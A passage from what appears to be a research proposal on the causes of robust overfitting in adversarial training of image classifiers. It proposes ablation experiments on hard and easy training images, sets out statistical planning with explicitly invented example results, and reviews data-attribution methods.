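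Suppose the median loss on hard images ends at 0.4 in a normal run, 1.5 in the branch without hard, low-loss images, and 1.3 in the branch without easy, low-loss images. If robust accuracy does not fall in either branch, the easy images may have played no part in robust overfitting, because the network failed to fit the hard images in both branches. Training the branch without easy, low-loss images for longer, until its median loss on hard images reaches 0.4, would allow a comparison with the normal run at equal fit instead of equal epochs. If robust accuracy then falls, the easy images did not cause the overfitting.

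### A loss floor on one group

A branch without easy, low-loss gradients may leave the easy images well fitted anyway, because training on similar images lowers their loss. A stricter experiment would use an active floor b on each chosen image:

$$\ell_{\text{floor}} = |\ell - b| + b$$

This equals the ordinary loss above b, but below b the gradient reverses and pushes the loss back up. Each of three branches would apply the floor to one group of 15,000 images (the hardest, the easiest or a random sample) and train normally on the rest.

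The floor should be lower than 1.5. With a floor of 0.69, the network can still classify an image correctly, but it can't become confident. Some easy images will already have a loss below 0.69 at epoch 99, and forcing the network to unlearn them could lower robustness by itself. The floor for each of these images should be its own average loss over the previous ten epochs.

If fitting hard images causes robust overfitting, the floor on hard images should prevent most of the fall and the floor on easy images should do little. The low-loss account predicts that the floor on easy images will have a large effect. A floor on 15,000 random images would cover about 4,500 of the hardest 15,000, so it should shrink the fall by roughly 30% if each of those hard images contributes equally. If all three floors work equally well, robust overfitting depends on how confident the network becomes overall.

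Yu and colleagues came closest to this with MLCAT, which raises the loss of every low-loss image, whatever its difficulty. Hameed and Buesser found that many images stayed far below the minimum loss MLCAT is supposed to enforce, so any new test should report the losses the images actually reach.

### Removing the same images at different times

The next experiment removes a fixed set of the hardest 15,000 images at epoch 0, 100 or 150. Matching runs remove the easiest 15,000 or a random 15,000 at the same epochs. Because the sets never change, an image can't return to training when its loss crosses a threshold. The table gives predictions for removing the hardest images.

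| Removal at | If hard images help early and harm late | If hard images harm throughout | If low-loss images cause the fall |
|---|---|---|---|
| Epoch 0 | No fall, but a lower peak | No fall, and the highest peak | Usual fall |
| Epoch 100 | No fall, and the highest peak | No fall, but a lower peak | Usual fall |
| Epoch 150 | Fall stops at 150 or reverses | Fall stops at 150 or reverses | Fall continues |

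Removing the hard images at epoch 150 would also show whether the damage lasts, because the network has memorised many of their labels by then. If robust accuracy recovers, the harm depends on continuing to train on those images, and if it does not, the damage persists without further training on them.

Existing results cover removing examples at the start of training and at about epoch 100. Lee and colleagues' pruning curves come from the best checkpoint, so they don't directly measure the later fall in accuracy. But in one comparison, Lee and colleagues measured final accuracy after either removing the hardest 5,000 images from the start or giving them random labels. The table shows the results under adaptive auto attack.

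| Hardest 5,000 images | Final robust accuracy, PGD training (%) | Final robust accuracy, TRADES (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Correct labels | 46.07 | 46.69 |
| Random labels | 45.67 | 46.15 |
| Removed | 48.81 | 48.78 |

With PGD training, removing 5,000 hard images, a tenth of the training set, raises final accuracy by 2.74 points. That may be around half of the usual fall from peak to final accuracy, based on a peak of 51.80% for the same kind of network in a shorter run. The estimate is rough because the schedules differ and removing the hard images could also change the peak. There is no control that removes the same number of easy or random images.

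Lee and colleagues also ran a small branching experiment. They trained a network on 10,000 hard and 10,000 random images until the learning rate dropped, then continued training separately on all 20,000, on only the random ones, and on only the hard ones. Robust test accuracy fell in both branches that kept the hard images and rose in the one without them. The two smaller training sets were the same size, so the number of images can't explain why their results differed. A branch with 10,000 easy images would have tested the low-loss account directly.

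### Softer labels for hard images

Softening the labels of hard images prevents the network from becoming too confident about them, but it also changes what the network learns about the other classes. An experiment can separate these effects by holding confidence fixed and varying the quality of the label. The table shows four treatments of a hard photograph of a cat that looks a little like a dog.

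| Treatment | Cat | Dog | Truck | Other seven classes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One-hot label | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Informative soft label | 0.60 | 0.30 | 0.01 | 0.09 |
| Scrambled soft label | 0.60 | 0.01 | 0.30 | 0.09 |
| One-hot label with a floor at 0.51 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

The probabilities in the informative label would come from the reference networks' predictions under attack. The scrambled label would keep the same probability for "cat" but assign the other probabilities to the wrong classes. A loss of 0.51 corresponds to a true-class probability of 0.60, so the last three treatments all have the same target confidence in "cat".

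If wrong targets cause the fall in robust test accuracy, the informative label should work best and the scrambled label should do worse than the floor. If low loss on hard images causes it, all three should help about equally. Lee and Chung found that shuffling the labels of unlearnable images hardly changed robust test accuracy over the course of training, which makes the second outcome more likely.

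The experiment should also apply the same four treatments to an equal number of easy images. Lee and colleagues compared smoothing on hard and easy images separately, but they did not vary the quality of the soft labels or test a floor at the same confidence.

### Adding hard images to an easy training set

Removal can reduce the fall for reasons that have little to do with its cause. Producing a fall on demand would be stronger evidence. The starting point would be a run on the easiest 20,000 CIFAR-10 images, where little or no fall should occur. From the checkpoint at epoch 99, separate branches would add:

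- 1,000, 2,500 or 5,000 hard images
- 5,000 further images that are as easy as possible
- 5,000 random images from the rest of the training set
- 5,000 hard images with a loss floor at 1.5

If fitting hard images causes robust overfitting, the fall in robust test accuracy should grow with the number of hard images and be absent when the floor keeps the network from fitting them. If training on them is enough, whether or not the network fits them, the fall should appear even with the floor. The extra easy images should have no effect under either version. The strict low-loss account predicts a fall even in the easy-only run.

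An earlier study of memorisation did something similar. Xu, Liu and colleagues (2021), in *Towards the Memorization Effect of Neural Networks in Adversarial Training*, used a score that other researchers had developed for ordinary training:

$$\mathrm{mem}(i) = P(\text{correct on } i \mid i \text{ in training set}) - P(\text{correct on } i \mid i \text{ left out})$$

Xu and colleagues sorted CIFAR-100 images by how much more often networks classify an image correctly when they have trained on it. For example, an image classified correctly 95% of the time after training on it and 30% of the time otherwise has a score of 0.65. They called images with scores above 0.15 atypical (about 40% of the training set) and images with scores below 0.02 typical. They then trained ResNet-18 with PGD on all the typical images plus none, 20% or all of the atypical ones.

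Including all the atypical images in training lowered the final network's robust accuracy on typical test images from 52% to 44%, and its accuracy on the unaltered versions from 92% to 85%. More training data usually helps, so the atypical images must have done enough harm to outweigh any benefit from the larger set. They did no such harm in ordinary training. Xu and colleagues suggest that the harmful images resemble another class, as when a plate looks like an apple.

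They also found that robust accuracy on atypical test images stayed at about 10% throughout normal training, so robust overfitting on CIFAR-100 must come mostly from falling robust accuracy on other test images. But they compared the training sets only over the final epochs, so the 8-point loss could come from a lower peak, a steeper fall or both.

Lee and Chung addressed part of this by replacing learnable images with unlearnable ones, and saw a steeper fall. But their unlearnable images were present from the start of training. Adding hard images at epoch 99, with and without a floor, would test whether the harm comes specifically from fitting them late.

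### Measuring the fall

All these experiments need AutoAttack, because PGD can overestimate robustness when labels are softer or gradients are unusual. On SVHN, smoothing by difficulty gave Lee and colleagues 76.53% accuracy under PGD but 42.01% under adaptive auto attack. They noted that the PGD figure looked like gradient masking, in which the gradients no longer lead the attack to adversarial examples. Chengyu Dong and colleagues found that PGD also tends to overestimate the robustness of networks trained on hard images, so it would bias these comparisons.

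Researchers should use a held-out set to choose the best checkpoint. If they pick the highest of 100 test results instead, luck inflates the peak. Suppose robust accuracy varies randomly from epoch to epoch around a constant average, with a standard deviation of 0.3 points. The best of 100 independent results will be about 0.75 points above the average, so accuracy will seem to drop by about 0.75 points between the best and final checkpoints even without robust overfitting. Many published remedies have drops of about that size.

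The 1,000 held-out images that Rice and colleagues used are enough for early stopping but not for fine comparisons. At 50% accuracy, the standard error is 1.6 percentage points for 1,000 images, 0.7 for 5,000 and 0.5 for the 10,000 test images. Setting aside 5,000 training images would make the choice of checkpoint more reliable but would shrink the training set in every branch.

Peak accuracy, final accuracy and the difference between them should be reported for each branch. If a treatment lowers the peak from 48% to 43% and leaves final accuracy at 42%, the drop shrinks from 6 points to 1, but the final model is no more robust. A treatment counts as prevention only if it also raises final accuracy.

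The main comparisons should cover CIFAR-10, CIFAR-100 and SVHN at budgets such as 2/255, 4/255, 8/255 and 12/255, with examples ranked by difficulty again at each budget. Lee and colleagues trained Wide ResNets on the hardest 10,000 CIFAR-10 images and got 22.54% robust accuracy at 2/255, but only 9.04% at 4/255 and 8.68% at 8/255. Training on hard images therefore still gives some robustness against a weak attack. If the accounts are right that budget matters, leaving out any of the four cells at 2/255 should have little effect on the small fall in robust accuracy at that budget.

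### Statistics and a worked example

Yu and colleagues report that the standard deviation over five runs was below 0.6 points. If s is the standard deviation of the best-to-last drop in each branch and n is the number of seeds (random starting points), the standard error of a difference between two branches is

$$s\sqrt{\frac{2}{n}} = 0.6 \times \sqrt{\frac{2}{5}} \approx 0.38$$

With five seeds in each branch, the 95% confidence interval extends about 0.88 points either side of the measured difference, assuming the drop varies no more than the accuracies do. If the best and final accuracies varied independently, each with a standard deviation of 0.6 points, the drop would have a standard deviation of 0.85 points and the standard error of the difference would be 0.54 points.

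Comparisons between branches that share a checkpoint should be more precise, because a good or bad starting network affects all the branches. If the drops of two branches have a correlation of 0.5 across seeds, comparing them seed by seed reduces the standard error from 0.38 to 0.27. The analysis would use these paired differences, but the unpaired figure is safer for planning.

Let Δ₀ be the drop in the normal branch, Δ(A) the drop without cell A, and Δ(R_A) the drop in its random control. The share of the fall that cell A explains, beyond the effect of training on fewer images, is

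$$S(A) = \frac{\Delta(R_A) - \Delta(A)}{\Delta_0}$$

The following results are invented. They assume a normal drop of 5.9 points under AutoAttack, close to the published figure.

| Cell left out | Drop (points) | Drop in random control (points) | Difference (points) | Share explained |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hard, high loss | 2.9 | 5.5 | 2.6 | 44% |
| Hard, low loss | 1.4 | 5.4 | 4.0 | 68% |
| Easy, high loss | 5.8 | 5.9 | 0.1 | 2% |
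| Easy, low loss | 4.3 | 4.9 | 0.6 | 10% |

The shares add up to 124% because many hard images pass through both hard cells, so stopping them before or after they cross the threshold prevents some of the same damage.

For hard, low-loss images, the confidence interval runs from 3.12 to 4.88 points, or 53% to 83% of the 5.9-point fall (ignoring the uncertainty in the fall itself). For easy, low-loss images, it runs from −5% to 25% of the fall. Five seeds would therefore be enough to tell these two groups apart, but not to show that easy images are harmless. Measuring a difference to within half a point would take about 12 seeds per branch.

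The experiment needs a moderate amount of computing. Lee and colleagues took two hours on one graphics card to train a ResNet-18 on 10,000 images for 200 epochs with a five-step attack. At that rate, 100 epochs on all of CIFAR-10 with a ten-step attack would take about nine hours. The normal branch, the four cells and their four random controls make nine branches per seed, or 45 with five seeds. Adding the reference runs and the training up to epoch 99 brings the total to about 550 hours, or 23 days on one card. The matched gradients, quantile rules and other datasets would each need further runs.

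### Results that would count against each account

Researchers should fix the decision rules before they see the results. A reasonable rule is that a cell explains most of the fall if its share is at least 50% and its whole confidence interval is above 30%. It explains little if the whole interval is below 30%. The main comparison would be between hard and easy low-loss images on CIFAR-10 at 8/255. Naming it in advance keeps researchers from picking the most favourable of several dozen comparisons afterwards.

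A result also counts only if the intervention worked. If the easy images end up with a loss of 0.05 even though training left out their gradients, the model has still fit them, and the branch provides little evidence about whether fitting them is harmful.

| Result | Counts against |
|---|---|
| Leaving out hard, high-loss images explains little, and the network does not fit them | Both versions of the high-loss account, and the fitted-hard-example hypothesis |
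| Leaving out hard, low-loss images explains most of the fall | The claim that trying to fit hard images is enough to do harm |
| Leaving out hard, low-loss images explains little, and their loss stays near 1.5 | The fitted-hard-example hypothesis |
| Leaving out easy, low-loss images explains little, and their loss stays up | The strict low-loss account |
| Leaving out easy, low-loss images explains most, and the network still fits the hard ones | Every explanation that blames only hard images |
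| The random controls prevent the fall as well as the chosen cells do | Every explanation that depends on which images train |

The invented results would favour the fitted-hard-example hypothesis and count against both the strict low-loss account and the idea that trying to fit hard images is enough. The 44% for hard, high-loss images has an interval from 29% to 59%, so under these rules it counts as neither "most" nor "little".

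A mixed outcome is quite possible. Suppose hard, low-loss images explain 40% of the fall and easy, low-loss images explain 35%. Both strict accounts would be wrong, because each omits a group that does substantial harm. Which group is worse would depend on the unit of comparison. If the branches leave out an average of 16,000 hard images and 24,000 easy ones, the shares are 2.5% and 1.5% per thousand images, so hard images are worse by that measure.

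But if the average gradient strengths are 0.5 and 0.1, the branches remove 8,000 and 2,400 units of gradient. The shares are then 5% and 15% per thousand units, so easy images do more harm per unit of gradient. The first comparison would be more useful for choosing which images to remove, and the second for explaining how the damage happens.

The other experiments could help explain a mixed result. If active floors on hard and easy images both work, and a floor on random images works just as well, the network's overall confidence would be the most plausible cause. If adding hard images produces a fall in robust test accuracy but adding easy ones never does, easy images may only worsen overfitting that hard images start.

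A result from CIFAR-10 alone should not settle the general question, because robust overfitting may have different causes on different datasets. For example, hard images might explain most of the fall in robust test accuracy on CIFAR-10 but little of it on SVHN.

### Whether data attribution could replace retraining

Data attribution methods estimate how much each training example affects a model's behaviour. If they worked for adversarial training, researchers could use them to estimate which images lower robust accuracy without running dozens of branches.

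The direct method is to train networks with and without each image. Lee and colleagues define several scores based on this method for finding hard images, but they use error counts instead because so many training runs would be impractical. A full adversarial run of their Wide ResNet took 47 hours, so 50,000 runs would take about 270 years on one card.

Training on random subsets takes less compute but is too noisy to measure the effect of a single image. If 200 networks each train on a random half of the images, about 100 networks will have seen any given image and about 100 will not. With a standard deviation of 0.6 points across networks, the standard error of the difference between the two groups is 0.085 points. If 15,000 images share a 6-point fall equally, each accounts for 0.0004 points, about 1/200 of the standard error.

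Influence functions avoid retraining. Zhu and Cangelosi (2025), in *Revisiting Data Attribution for Influence Functions*, describe them as a first-order estimate of what happens when a training example is removed or counts for slightly more. For n training examples, removing example z changes the loss on a test image by about

$$\frac{1}{n}\,\nabla\ell_{\text{test}}^{\top}\, H^{-1}\, \nabla\ell_z$$

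where both gradients are with respect to the weights, and the matrix H describes how the training loss curves around the final weights. A negative result means that removing z should help. For a network with 11 million weights, H has 11 million rows and columns, so practical methods only approximate the product with its inverse.

The estimate is doubtful for three reasons. It is meant for small changes, but the proposed branches remove thousands of images. In adversarial training, removing an image changes the network and therefore the attacks on all the other images. And because the estimate is based on the final weights, it can't show whether training on an image was harmful at epoch 20 or at epoch 120.

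The estimates can also be unstable. *Natural Geometry of Robust Data Attribution* (2025) notes that small changes in the training data can greatly alter influence rankings, and that a simple Euclidean analysis could not certify any pair of rankings as stable. In *Distributional Training Data Attribution*, Mlodozeniec, Reid and colleagues (2025) point out that standard methods ignore chance differences between networks trained on the same data from different starting points. They try instead to predict how the distribution of results depends on the training set. They also derive influence functions without assuming a convex loss, which removes one theoretical objection to using them on deep networks.

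Work that applies such tools to adversarial training has mostly asked other questions. Deng, Dwork and colleagues (2020), in *Interpreting Robust Optimization via Adversarial Influence Functions*, measure how the trained weights change as the perturbation budget rises from zero:

$$\mathcal{I} = \left.\frac{d\theta_{\varepsilon}}{d\varepsilon}\right|_{\varepsilon=0}$$

This gives one direction of change for the whole model, not a score for each image. The main theory assumes a strongly convex loss and small budgets, but robust overfitting is weakest when budgets are small.

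*Towards Efficient Data Valuation Based on the Shapley Value* (2019) scores training examples on MNIST, a set of handwritten digits. An example's Shapley value is its average contribution over all the subsets it could be added to, with equal weight for each subset size. When the test set contained more adversarial examples, adversarial training examples became more valuable and ordinary ones less so. The choice of test set can therefore change which training images look harmful. The influence scores of Xu and colleagues are more relevant to the dispute, but they used the scores to sort images into typical and atypical, and measured the harm by retraining networks.

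Methods that follow a model through training suit the question better. *On the Fragility of Data Attribution When Learning Is Distributed* (2026) lists them as one of four main families of attribution methods. A simple version for robust overfitting would add up how each training image's gradient lines up with the gradient of the test images that lose their robustness:

$$\text{score}(z) = \sum_{t=100}^{200} \eta_t\, \nabla\ell_{\text{test}}(\theta_t)\cdot\nabla\ell_z(\theta_t)$$

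Here η_t is the learning rate at epoch t, and both losses are measured under attack. Small steps on z tended to lower the loss on those test images if the score is positive, and to raise it if the score is negative. A suitable target would be the test images that Lee and Chung call forgotten, which are robust at the best epoch but not at the last.

These scores would take little enough compute to calculate for all 50,000 images, and could show whether the harmful ones are mostly hard, recently fitted or neither. They would still be estimates, so retraining would be needed to check them. One branch could leave out the 5,000 images with the most negative scores, while others leave out the 5,000 hardest or a random 5,000. The test images used to choose which training images to leave out would have to be separate from those used to measure the result. If the first branch prevents more of the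 fall in robust accuracy than the others, the scores contain information about which images are harmful that difficulty alone does not provide.
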